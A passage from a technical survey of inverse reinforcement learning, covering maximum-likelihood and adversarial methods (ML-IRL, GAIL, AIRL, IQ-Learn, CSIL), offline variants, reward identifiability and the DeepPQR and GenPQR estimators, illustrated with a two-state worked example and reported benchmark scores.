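A small change in w affects V_w(s₀) directly, through the rewards, and indirectly, through the change in the best policy. The indirect effect vanishes to first order because the policy is already at a maximum. The derivative of V_w(s₀) is therefore just the vector of feature expectations of the model's policy π_w, and

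∇L(w) = μ_E − μ(π_w)

Each step raises the weights of features that the expert collects more of than the model does, and lowers the others. The difference between the expert's and the model's feature totals determines only the change in the weights, whereas in Abbeel and Ng's projection method it determines the reward itself. The weights therefore settle at a useful value.

In the two-state example, a policy that starts in A and heads for B with probability p has feature expectations (2 − p, p). An expert who heads for B nine times in ten therefore has feature expectations (1.1, 0.9). With both weights at zero, the model has p = 0.5 and feature expectations (1.5, 0.5), so the gradient is (−0.4, 0.4). Adding the gradient to the weights gives a reward difference d of 0.8 and raises p to about 0.60. After ten such steps, d is 3.41 and is converging to 4.39.

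Each of these steps requires solving the forward problem again, because the weights have changed. The program solves the soft Bellman equations to find π_w, then computes how often each feature occurs under π_w. Abbeel and Ng's method has the same slow loop. When the reward is linear, the search cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not global, because V_w(s₀) is the maximum of functions that are linear in w, so it is convex and L(w) is concave.

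### One policy step, one reward step

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, avoid finishing the forward problem. Their algorithm, ML-IRL, takes one step towards the best policy, then immediately adjusts the reward. The reward can be any smooth function with parameters θ, such as a neural network. Its derivatives with respect to θ then take the place of the features in the gradient. Each pass goes as follows:

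1. Compute the soft Q-function of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Replace the policy with one that chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q).
3. Take one trajectory from the expert's demonstrations and generate another by running the new policy.
4. Add up the discounted derivatives of the reward along each trajectory, and subtract the policy's total from the expert's.
5. Move θ a small distance in the resulting direction.

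The policy in step 3 may be far from the one the gradient formula requires. Zeng and colleagues keep it close by changing the reward slowly. Each policy step shrinks the error in the Q-function by a factor of γ, while each reward step adds an error proportional to its own size. For a run of K passes, they set the step size proportional to 1/√K. They prove that two quantities, averaged over the passes, fall at least as fast as 1/√K. One is the largest gap in log-probability between the current policy and the exact softmax policy for the current reward. The other is the squared length of the likelihood's gradient, and halving the bound on it takes four times as many passes.

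The theorem assumes that, under every policy, the influence of the agent's starting point on its later position decays at a geometric rate. Strictly, this fails even in the two-state example, because an agent that always stays never leaves the first state. However, the softmax policies that the algorithm produces do visit both states. The theorem also assumes that the reward's derivatives are bounded and change smoothly with θ. It guarantees only that the algorithm reaches a point where the gradient is small. For a linear reward this point is close to the maximum, but for a neural network it may not be. Step 1 must also be exact, but in their experiments Zeng and colleagues replaced steps 1 and 2 with a few updates of soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for softmax policies.

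The experiments used five simulated robots, with one expert trajectory for each and six random seeds. One version of ML-IRL learned a reward for states only, and the other learned a reward for states and actions. The table compares both versions with cloning and with f-IRL, which fits a state-only reward by bringing the learner's distribution of visited states close to the expert's. Scores are total true reward.

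| Robot | Cloning | f-IRL | ML-IRL, states only | ML-IRL, states and actions | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | −2 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 78 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

Cloning fails almost completely with so little data. ML-IRL's lead over f-IRL is much smaller. The better version of ML-IRL is ahead by 9% on the Ant and by less than 3% on the other robots, and neither version beats f-IRL on all five.

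### A game between reward and policy

The likelihood can also be written as a game. One player chooses a reward that makes the expert look good compared with the learner, and the other chooses a policy that earns as much of that reward as possible while keeping its entropy high:

max over r, min over π: E_E[r] − E_π[r] − H(π)

E_E[r] and E_π[r] are the discounted rewards that the expert and the learner collect, and H(π) is the policy's discounted causal entropy. When the second player plays its best reply to a given reward, the objective becomes E_E[r] − V(s₀), which is the likelihood L derived above.

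Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, allowed the reward to be any function of state and action, subtracted a convex penalty on it, and swapped the order of the optimisations over reward and policy. This eliminates the reward from the problem, which becomes a search for a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. The occupancy measure is the expected discounted number of times that a policy visits each state–action pair, and the penalty on the reward determines how closeness is measured. With no penalty, the policy has to match the expert's occupancy measure exactly. If the only permitted rewards are weighted sums of features with a weight vector of length at most 1, closeness is the distance between feature expectations, as in Abbeel and Ng's method.

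An exact match is a bad aim when the demonstrations are few, because the learner would have to avoid every state–action pair that happens to be missing from them. Ho and Ermon therefore chose a penalty that leads to a softer comparison. *GAIL*, the resulting method, makes this comparison with a classifier D that estimates the probability that a state–action pair came from the expert. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the classifier's objective as

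max over D: E_E[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))]

GAIL alternates between training the classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's and taking a reinforcement learning step that moves the learner towards behaviour the classifier labels as the expert's. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) explains that this amounts to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, with a bonus for entropy. SCIRL and CSI also train a classifier, but to predict which action the expert takes rather than whether the expert or the learner is acting.

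GAIL yields a policy but no usable reward. If the learner succeeds, the two sets of behaviour are indistinguishable, and the best the classifier can do is answer 0.5 everywhere. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the reason that GAIL's classifier is unsuitable as a reward. Their own method, AIRL, builds the learner's policy into the classifier:

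D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / ( exp f(s,a) + π(a|s) )

This classifier also ends at 0.5, but by making f(s,a) equal to log π(a|s), so f retains what the method has learned. In both states of the two-state example, f becomes log 0.9 for the action that leads to B and log 0.1 for the other. Like CSI's reward, this one merely restates the policy. Fu and colleagues saw the same in some experiments, where such a reward failed after the environment changed.

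They therefore split f into a reward for the current state and a shaping term:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

In the example, f must be ln 9 higher for landing in B than for landing in A. Only the term γh(s′) depends on where the agent lands, so h(B) − h(A) = 2 ln 9. The value of f must also be the same whichever state the agent starts from, so g(B) − g(A) must equal h(B) − h(A). The state reward g therefore has d = 4.39, the maximum likelihood answer. In general, Fu and colleagues prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if the transitions are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the transitions link the states in a suitable way.

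Adversarial training can be fragile. On the five robots above, GAIL reached about 20% to 78% of the expert's score. Zeng and colleagues left AIRL out of that comparison because it performed poorly despite a lot of tuning.

The transfer test did include AIRL. It used a four-legged robot and a disabled version of the same robot. In one setting, each method received demonstrations from the intact robot but learned its reward and policy on the disabled one. In the other, each method learned a reward on the intact robot, and a new policy for the disabled robot was then trained on that reward.

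| What transfers | AIRL | f-IRL | ML-IRL, states only | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | −5 | 189 | 222 | 320 |
| Learned reward | 130 | 156 | 188 | 320 |

ML-IRL's reward was the best of those learned, but a policy trained on it earned only 59% of the return possible with the true reward. The comparison also covers only one pair of robots.

### When likelihood and the game disagree

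The derivation of the gradient relied on values cancelling *on average*. They may not cancel in a finite set of demonstrations, because the states the expert reached may be better or worse than expected. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that maximum likelihood and the min-max game are equivalent with unlimited data, and also with any amount of data if the transitions are deterministic. Otherwise they differ by a correction term, which is the sum over the recorded steps of the value of the state reached minus its expected value.

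Suppose an expert can take a gamble that wins a prize half the time, or decline and get nothing. In ten recordings, it gambles five times and wins four. If the prize is worth w and the temperature is 1, the model gambles with probability sigmoid(w/2). Maximum likelihood uses only the choices. The expert gambled half the time, so the estimate is w = 0, which means the expert is indifferent. The game instead matches the number of prizes. The expert won in 40% of the recordings, so the model has to gamble 80% of the time, which gives w = 2 ln 4, or about 2.77. If the expert had won all five gambles, no finite w would be large enough. The game therefore attributes the expert's luck to a preference, but this error disappears as the number of recordings grows.

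ML-IRL has the same flaw, even though it is named for maximum likelihood. Its reward step compares what the expert collected with what the policy collects, so on these ten recordings it would also move towards 2.77.

The alternative is harder to compute. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the correction makes the likelihood non-convex in general, while the game remains convex. They leave open whether any algorithm for random transitions can both make the best use of the data and run in a reasonable time.

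Their main result concerns how many demonstrations the game needs. For a linear reward and n recorded trajectories, they prove bounds on two errors that shrink in proportion to 1/n, whereas earlier bounds shrank only in proportion to 1/√n. Cutting the bound to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many trajectories instead of a hundred times as many. The first error is the excess Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the fitted policy predicts the expert's trajectories than the best policy that any linear reward can produce. The second is the squared error in the reward weights, which counts errors more heavily in directions that affect behaviour more.

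In the two-state example, with the weight of A fixed at zero, if the expert heads for B nine times in ten, the unweighted squared error in d after n choices is about 44/n for large n. After 100 choices, the estimate is typically off by about 0.67. If the expert heads for B 99 times in 100, the unweighted squared error is about nine times as large, because the expert's behaviour hardly changes with d. The weighted error is 1/n in both cases.

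The result has several conditions:

- The task has a fixed number of steps, and the features and weights are bounded.
- The temperature is above zero. The number of trajectories needed before the rate applies rises as the temperature falls.
- Every change in the weights changes the softmax policy. Separate weights for A and B violate this, because adding the same constant to both has no effect. Fixing one of them at zero solves the problem.

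The expert does not have to be a softmax expert, and the demonstrations do not have to cover every state. If the expert fits the model and the transitions are deterministic, no method can improve on the rate for the weights by more than a logarithmic factor.

If a softmax policy with k features describes the expert, cloning by maximum likelihood also gives an error of order k/n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is preferable when the reward is simple but the policy is hard to describe, and cloning in the opposite case. Their paper is purely theoretical, so the size of the difference in practice is unknown.

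### Searching over Q-functions

A softmax expert's Q-function determines both its policy and, through a soft version of the reversed Bellman equation, its reward. *IQ-Learn* uses this to remove the second player from the game. The reward becomes Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)], where V is the smooth maximum of the Q-values, and the policy becomes the softmax of Q. What remains is a single problem:

max over Q: E_E[ x − x²/(4α) ] − (1−γ)E[V(s₀)], where x = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]

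Here E_E is an average over the expert's discounted state–action pairs. The term x²/(4α) penalises large implied rewards on the expert's data. The objective is concave in Q, so the method has no inner loop and no adversary. With continuous actions, V(s) is hard to compute, so the method trains an explicit policy alongside Q to approximate it.

If the only data are the expert's transitions, the objective becomes

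max over Q: E_E[ log π_Q(a|s) ] − (1/4α) E_E[x²]

The first term is ordinary cloning. The second is a squared version of RCAL's penalty on implied rewards, and the paper notes the connection.

The penalty determines the offsets between states that cloning leaves open, but these offsets may be wrong. In the two-state example, suppose a tenth of the recorded states are A and the penalty is light, so that the policy matches the expert's nine choices in ten. Of the rewards that produce this policy, the one with the smallest sum of squares makes B worth only 0.88 more than A and adds 1.76 for whichever action led to B in the recordings. If somebody then swaps the controls, an agent in A keeps pressing "move" to collect the 1.76 and never leaves.

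Consistent with this, ML-IRL scored 222 and 188 in the transfer test, while IQ-Learn scored −12 and −1. *IQ-Learn* lists the dependence of its rewards on the environment's dynamics as a limitation. The rewards can look excellent in the original environment, and on the Hopper their correlation with the true rewards was 0.99.

IQ-Learn imitated experts very well in its own paper. From one demonstration it scored 5,227 on the Humanoid, close to the expert's 5,313, while the best of three adversarial methods scored 645. On the Half-Cheetah, IQ-Learn's paper reports 5,077, but Zeng and colleagues obtained only 4,176 with an expert of the same quality and described the training as unstable. They could not reproduce the published scores for the Ant and the Humanoid, so they copied them. Their comparison on the Ant is therefore misleading, because the two methods learned from different experts. IQ-Learn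 scored 4,363 with an expert that scored 4,700, or 93% of its expert's score, while ML-IRL scored 4,984 with an expert that scored 5,926, or 84%.

### A reward from a cloned policy

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, start with a clone and turn it into a reward. Their method, CSIL, has three steps:

1. Train a policy q(a|s) to predict the expert's actions, so that it falls back on a fixed prior policy p(a|s), such as uniform choice, in unfamiliar states.
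2. Define the reward as α( log q(a|s) − log p(a|s) ), where α is a temperature.
3. Improve the clone by soft reinforcement learning on this reward, at a temperature lower than α.

The clone is already optimal for this reward at temperature α, so the third step starts from a good policy. In adversarial methods, an initially random reward quickly undoes what the learner gained from cloning. Watson and colleagues also prove that a suitably regularised cloning objective is a lower bound on a version of the min-max objective.

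In the two-state example, with α = 1 and a uniform prior, the expert's usual action earns log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 and the other action earns −1.61. The reward is again the policy in another form. It is useful because every action earns zero in states outside the demonstrations, where the clone matches the prior, so an agent that strays there can do better by returning to familiar states and acting like the expert. In the three-state example from the discussion of SCIRL, this would take the agent from C to B, although the true reward made C the best state. Watson and colleagues say they are not trying to learn the true reward.

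The method depends on the clone returning to the prior in unfamiliar states. Ordinary neural networks tend to become confident about extreme actions there, so the method uses a final layer with periodic functions, which makes the network behave approximately like a statistical model that reverts to its prior.

In one small test, agents trained in a calm grid and were then tested with random wind. CSIL scored 0.044 against the expert's 0.052, and GAIL nearly matched CSIL at 0.043, while cloning and IQ-Learn scored 0.002. CSIL also matched or beat cloning on a simulated hand with 27 dimensions, where the adversarial and other min-max methods struggled. But CSIL failed on tasks that cloning could not solve even with many demonstrations, such as fitting a nut from camera images.

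### Learning from fixed data

ML-IRL and the adversarial methods need to run their policies in the environment or a simulator. Running them in the environment is often too dangerous, for example in medicine. A method that uses only recorded data has to estimate what would follow actions that nobody took, and optimisation will favour the actions whose estimates are too high.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, adapt ML-IRL to this situation. They first train several neural networks to predict the next state from recorded transitions, which may come from anyone. They then run the ML-IRL loop in this learned model, with a penalty U(s,a) added to the reward. In one version, the penalty is the largest spread that any of the networks predicts for the next state. The policy therefore avoids actions whose results the networks cannot predict well.

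The learned transition probabilities only need to be accurate along the expert's path. Zeng and colleagues replace the likelihood with a more convenient objective, and they bound the difference between the two by a constant times the average error in these probabilities over the expert's states and actions. For a linear reward, they prove that the loop approaches the reward with the highest likelihood.

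But this is the likelihood of an expert who plans with the learned world model and applies the researcher's penalty to poorly recorded actions. A real expert may know what those actions do. In the two-state example, suppose the data are so thin that both actions in A carry a penalty of 1. The penalty then accounts for part of the expert's preference for B, so the estimate of d falls from 4.39 to 3.39.

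In tests on three simulated robots with three kinds of recorded data each, the method had the best average score in six of nine cases. It came closest to the expert on the Half-Cheetah when the transitions included expert data, scoring 11,231, compared with 12,175 for the expert and 4,472 for cloning. When the transitions came only from a mediocre policy, the score fell to 7,641. All three losses were on the Hopper, and two were very small. In the third, the method scored 2,453 (standard deviation 717) and a rival scored 3,073 (standard deviation 539).

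Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, drops both the world model and the policy. The method alternates between a Q-function and a reward:

1. Fit Q to the current reward by making the two sides of the soft Bellman equation agree on the recorded transitions. At the same time, minimise α( log Σ_b exp Q(s,b) − Q(s,a) ) for the recorded actions a.
2. With Q fixed, fit the reward to Q(s,a) − γV(s′).

The extra term in step 1 comes from conservative Q-learning, a method for reinforcement learning from fixed data. The term lowers the values of actions missing from the data relative to those present. Step 2 is a regression because, as Park points out, the likelihood does not depend on the reward when Q is fixed, so its gradient with respect to the reward is zero.

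Step 1 computes Q from the reward, and this regression, step 2, largely reverses it by computing the reward from Q. Without the conservative term, any reward would come back unchanged, so the method can learn about the expert only through that term. The term is the negative log-probability of the recorded actions, which is the cloning objective. If the reward can take a separate value for every state and action, and both steps use the same data, the reward stops changing when the softmax of Q reproduces the recorded choices. The offsets between states then depend on the initial values, so BiCQL-ML constrains them even less than IQ-Learn, whose penalty at least selects one set of offsets. Park proves that the process converges to a unique answer, but only by assuming that each round brings any two candidate rewards closer together, which cannot be true when the process can stop at many different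 rewards.

With one expert trajectory, BiCQL-ML did best on three of four simulated robots, and another method was slightly ahead on the Half-Cheetah. Park compared it with cloning and two adversarial methods but not with the offline version of ML-IRL. To score each reward, Park trained a new policy on it in the simulator, so the final policies had experience of the environment that cloned policies never get.

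## Which rewards explain the same behaviour, and how can one be recovered?

BiCQL-ML can stop at many different rewards because they all fit the recorded choices equally well. For a softmax expert, a short formula describes every such reward and leads to a method that needs only a classifier and a few regressions. In the formulas below, the temperature is 1 and the discount factor is known.

### The log-probability as a reward

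Let the reward for each action be the logarithm of the probability that the expert chooses it, r(s,a) = log π(a|s). Suppose for a moment that every state has a value of zero. The Q-values then equal the rewards, and the smooth maximum in each state is

log Σ_a exp(log π(a|s)) = log Σ_a π(a|s) = log 1 = 0

This agrees with the assumption, and the soft Bellman equations have only one solution, so the values are zero. A softmax expert with these Q-values chooses each action with probability π(a|s), as the real expert does. With unlimited data, no other reward can have a higher likelihood.

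In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025) start from this trivial solution and work towards more useful ones. Finding the trivial solution requires only a clone of the expert's policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that cloning by maximum likelihood is equivalent to playing the min-max game over rewards of this form, even with little data and random transitions. The correction term that normally separates the two disappears because every state has the same value, so the expert's luck in those transitions makes no difference.

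### All the other rewards

For a softmax expert, the log-probability of an action is the action's Q-value minus the value of the state, so any reward R that explains the behaviour satisfies

R(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

So every reward that explains the behaviour is the log-probability plus a potential-based shaping term, and the potential is that reward's own value function. Cao and colleagues prove the converse, that replacing V(s) in the formula with any choice of number v(s) for each state gives a reward that explains the behaviour and has v as its value function. The expert's choices therefore carry no information about v.

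Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The choice probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the behaviour gives only n(k−1) independent probabilities, which leaves n numbers free. The two-state example has four rewards and two observed probabilities, so v(A) and v(B) are free. Here are four of the possible choices for an expert who heads for B nine times in ten.

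| Reward | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move | v(A) | v(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −2.30 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −2.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero for "stay" | 0 | 4.39 | 0 | −4.39 | 4.61 | 0.21 |
| Sum of zero in each state | −1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | −1.10 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| State only | 0 | 0 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.61 | 9.00 |

All four rewards predict that the expert heads for B 90% of the time, but they differ in which starting state is better for the expert. It is better off starting in A under the reward that gives zero for "stay", and in B under the state-only reward. Under the other two, the starting state makes no difference.

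### Choosing a reward by normalisation

The simplest way to select one reward is to impose a condition in every state, such as setting the reward of "stay" to zero or requiring the rewards in each state to sum to zero. Either condition supplies the one missing equation per state. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, attributes the classical result for a reference action, whose reward is known in every state, to Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

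This kind of normalisation is harmless in a one-off choice, because only differences between the options matter and any option can serve as the zero point. In a sequence of choices, it is an assumption about the expert's rewards, because adding the same amount to the reward of every action in B changes the incentive to get to B. Setting "stay" to zero in both states assumes that staying in A is exactly as rewarding as staying in B. Since the expert clearly makes an effort to be in B, the reward for moving there must then be 4.39, and the reward for moving back must be −4.39.

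This is the true reward if "stay" is worth nothing in either state, but if the expert simply likes being in B, it is wrong even though it fits every choice. An observer who knew that staying is worth 0 in A and 4.39 in B could use those numbers for the reference action and recover the state-only reward exactly.

### Choosing by the type of reward

A researcher may instead assume that the reward has a certain form, most commonly that it depends only on the state, as in AIRL's split reward.

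Cao and colleagues show that this assumption can be tested. A state-only reward exists if and only if some v satisfies, for every state and every pair of actions a and b,

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ( E[v(s′)|s,a] − E[v(s′)|s,b] )

In the two-state example, both equations have γ(v(B) − v(A)) on the right, so a state-only reward can explain the expert's behaviour only if the expert chooses B equally often from A and from B. No such reward would explain an expert that moved from A to B 90% of the time but stayed in B only 80% of the time. In such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest the least-squares solution for v, which in a certain sense minimises the reward's dependence on the action.

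Even when a state-only reward exists, it may not be unique. Two states are linked if, from some state (possibly one of the two), one action can lead to the first and another action to the second. For example, A and B are linked because the expert can reach either from A. If the transitions are deterministic, the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when a chain of links connects all the states. Cao and colleagues extend this result to random transitions, provided the actions are varied enough, and point out that Fu and colleagues had left the role of the actions unclear in their version for AIRL. Uniqueness fails for a worker who alternates between day and night shifts. Every day leads to a night and every night to a day, whatever the worker chooses, so day states and night states are never linked. With γ = 0.5, adding 1 to the reward of every day state and subtracting 2 from the reward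 of every night state changes no decision, because each day's bonus exactly offsets the discounted loss of the following night.

A deadline can also help identify the reward. At the last step there is no future to consider, so the expert's choices depend only on immediate rewards. Earlier choices then show how much the expert values the states it can reach. Cao and colleagues prove that these choices determine the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same over time, the final payoff is known, and the expert's possible paths are varied enough. In the two-state example, two-step episodes that start in A are sufficient.

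If the reward can change from step to step, the ambiguity returns. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) handles this by preferring rewards that are sparse or have low rank, meaning that a few basic patterns generate the whole table of rewards. In several gridworlds, the resulting rewards were easier to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods. As with RCAL, the benefit depends on the real reward having the preferred form.

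### Watching the expert under other conditions

Data from a different environment can help identify the reward, although more data from the same one do not, because the rewards in the table above predict different behaviour once the environment changes. The next table shows how often a softmax expert would choose "move" in A.

| Conditions | Zero for "stay" | Sum of zero | State only |
|---|---|---|---|
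| Original | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Discount factor of 0.9 | 61% | 90% | 98% |
| Controls swapped | 99.9% | 90% | 10% |
| "Move" fails in A | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| Discount factor of 2/3, "move" works half the time | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the expert gives more weight to future rewards. This gives it more reason to go to B if it is rewarded for being there, but less reason to hurry if it is rewarded for the move itself. When "move" fails in A, both actions lead back to A, so the choice between them depends only on their immediate rewards.

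Cao and colleagues prove that observing two experts with the same reward is enough to identify it up to a constant, if their discount factors or transitions differ in a way the paper calls value-distinguishing. The theorem assumes that both experts have the same known temperature. With n states and k actions, comparing their choices gives nk linear equations for 2n unknown state values, so two environments usually suffice when the actions have varied effects.

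The last row of the table is an exception because the three rewards still make the same prediction, even though both the discount factor and the transitions have changed. The expert is more patient but its actions are less effective, and the two changes cancel here. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the general condition. If shaping with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same new reward, the expert's behaviour in the two environments cannot distinguish that reward from the original. The last row meets this condition because adding 1 to the potential of A in the original example changes every reward by the same amount as adding 1.5 to it under the last row's conditions.

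Even when two environments identify the reward in principle, the equations may be badly conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated probabilities cause large errors in the reward. If the second expert has a discount factor of 0.51 instead of 0.9, the zero-for-"stay" reward predicts "move" in A 89.6% of the time and the state-only reward 90.4%. That gap reaches twice the standard error only after nearly 6,000 choices in A.

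*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on the result of Cao and colleagues. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) considers a teacher who gives feedback about a reward and can choose the environment in which to give it. One example uses two gridworlds with the same features but different layouts. Feedback in the first leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the second, while feedback in the second yields a reward that works in both. This happens because the possible paths in each layout let the teacher compare different combinations of features. Choosing an informative environment can therefore matter more than collecting more feedback in an uninformative one.

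### Reading values from choice frequencies

Often there is only one environment, and the researcher has to rely on a normalisation to recover the reward. In economics, most early estimators for dynamic choice models solved the forward problem again for every candidate reward. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, avoided this repeated computation by estimating the choice probabilities first.

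They prove that the probabilities in a state determine the differences in value between the actions, for a wide class of distributions of the unseen shocks. For a softmax expert, the relationship is

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)

A second relationship gives the value of the whole state from any single action:

V(s) = Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)

If an expert rarely takes an option whose value we know, the other options must be much better, and the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it measures by how much.

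Hotz and Miller applied this to contraception and fertility, using a 1975 survey of married couples in the United States. In a simplified version of their model, a couple decides each period whether to choose sterilisation, which is irreversible. Nothing remains to be decided afterwards, so the value of that option is the expected utility from the children the couple already has. The share of similar couples who choose sterilisation in the next period then gives the value of reaching that period without it, so the researcher does not have to work backwards through the rest of the couple's life. *A simulation estimator for dynamic models of discrete choice* (Hotz, Miller and colleagues, 1994) used simulation to extend the approach to problems that have no such final option.

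### DeepPQR

Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020), in *Deep PQR*, combined this idea with neural networks. Their method, DeepPQR, assumes a reference action a₀, which they call an anchor action, with a known reward g(s) in every state. It estimates the policy, the Q-function and the reward, in that order:

1. Estimate the expert's policy π. Geng and colleagues use AIRL for this, but any method that gives probabilities will do.
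2. Estimate the Q-values of the reference action by repeated regression, using Q(s,a₀) = g(s) + γE[ Q(s′,a₀) − log π(a₀|s′) ]. The other Q-values follow from the log-probabilities.
3. Fit another regression for the expected value of the next state, and subtract γ times this value from the Q-values to get the reward.

Step 2 resembles solving an MDP with only one action, so it involves no search for a best policy. In the two-state example, with "stay" as the reference action and a reward of zero, the equation for A is Q = 0.5(Q + 2.30), which gives Q = 2.30. The same calculation for B gives 0.11. In A, the Q-value of "move" is 2.20 higher than that of "stay", which makes it 4.50. The value of B is 0.11 + 0.11, which comes to 0.21 when the terms are added before rounding. The reward for "move" in A is therefore 4.50 − 0.5 × 0.21 = 4.39.

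Geng and colleagues prove that this recovers the true reward if the policy estimate is exact, the transition probabilities are known and the assumption about the reference action holds. In their simulations, DeepPQR estimated the reward more accurately than a linear economic model, AIRL and a baseline they call MaxEnt-IRL. That baseline treats its estimated Q-function as the reward, so its large error is weak evidence about maximum entropy methods that solve the soft Bellman equations.

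Geng and colleagues also applied DeepPQR to 11 airlines deciding which of 1,770 routes between American cities to enter. Staying out was the reference action, with its reward set to zero. The five routes with the highest estimated reward for American Airlines all involved Dallas, its largest hub. DeepPQR also predicted the airlines' decisions better than the linear model did. When Geng and colleagues raised the number of non-stop competitors on each route from five to nine in the model, most airlines became less likely to enter, but American Airlines became more likely to. They attribute this implausible result to factors missing from the data. Normalisation cannot correct this error, because the error affects the estimated effect of competition.

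### GenPQR

DeepPQR requires an action with a known reward, and its second step learns only from the occasions when the expert took that action. The current version of the paper by van der Laan and colleagues, first posted in September 2025, removes both restrictions with a method called GenPQR (generalized policy-to-Q-to-reward). The researcher chooses weights μ(a|s) that sum to 1 in each state, and a target g(s) for the weighted average of the rewards:

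Σ_a μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s) for every state s

Putting all the weight on one action gives DeepPQR's condition. Equal weights with a target of zero make the rewards in each state sum to zero. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that, if the log-probabilities and g are bounded, exactly one bounded reward both explains the behaviour and meets the condition. It comes from two formulas:

Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γE[ Σ_b μ(b|s′) Q(s′,b) ]

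r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ_b μ(b|s) Q(s,b) + g(s)

The upper formula is the ordinary Bellman equation for evaluating the fixed policy μ, with the expert's log-probability minus g as the reward. It is linear in Q because it contains no maximum, hard or smooth. The lower formula measures how much better each action is than the average under μ, then adds the target.

To see why this works, write c(s) for minus the average of Q(s,b) under μ. Substituting the upper formula into the lower one gives

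r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + c(s) − γE[c(s′)]

This reward is the log-probability plus a shaping term, so it explains the behaviour. Averaging the lower formula under μ gives g(s), so the reward also meets the condition.

In the two-state example with equal weights and g = 0, the average log-probability in each state is (−0.11 − 2.30)/2 = −1.20. The average Q-value m is therefore the same in both states and satisfies m = −1.20 + 0.5m, so m = −2.41. The expert's usual action has a Q-value of −0.11 − 1.20 = −1.31, which is 1.10 above the average, and the other action is 1.10 below it. These differences, 1.10 and −1.10, are the rewards in the earlier table.

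The method thus has two steps, classification and policy evaluation. For the evaluation, van der Laan and colleagues mainly use fitted Q-evaluation, which works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to estimate log π(a|s), and start with Q equal to zero everywhere.
2. For each recorded transition, compute log π(a|s) − g(s) plus γ times the average of the current Q-values in the next state, weighted by μ.
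3. Fit a regression that predicts these numbers from the state and action, and use it as the new Q.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then compute the reward.

With perfect regressions, each round would shrink the remaining error by a factor of γ, so the number of rounds only has to grow with the logarithm of the sample size. Fitted Q-evaluation keeps the next-state values fixed during each regression, so the noise from random transitions averages out. Kang explains why directly minimising the squared difference between the two sides of the equation on the recorded transitions fails when transitions are random. A single observed next state gives an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side, but squaring the difference adds the variance of that estimate, so the fit is biased towards Q-functions whose next-state values vary little.

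CSI also uses a classifier and a regression, but it takes the offsets between states from the classifier, which has no information about them. GenPQR computes these offsets from a condition the researcher states. It can also take a policy from maximum entropy or adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and find the reward that meets a new normalisation, without repeating the original optimisation.

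### What makes the estimate inaccurate

Van der Laan and colleagues bound the average error in the reward over the expert's data. The bound has two parts, the error in the policy evaluation and the error in the log-probabilities. The log-probability error counts more heavily as the discount factor approaches 1, because a mistake in one state spreads to the states that lead to it. Both parts grow when the normalisation gives weight to actions that the expert seldom takes. The log-probability part also grows when following μ leads to states that are rare in the data.

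The choice of normalisation therefore affects accuracy as well as meaning. In the two-state example, the largest ratio of μ(a|s) to π(a|s) is 10 if μ puts all its weight on "stay", 5 if it weights the actions equally, and 1 if it is the expert's own policy. The bound grows at least as fast as the square root of this ratio.

A nearly deterministic expert is the worst case, because the method needs the logarithms of very small probabilities. With 1,000 recorded choices in a state, the estimated log-probability of an action the expert takes one time in ten has a standard error of about 0.09. An action the expert takes one time in a thousand has a 37% chance of never appearing, in which case the logarithm of its observed frequency is minus infinity. The bound for fitted Q-evaluation includes one divided by the square root of the smallest action probability, so a probability a hundred times smaller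 makes that quantity ten times larger.

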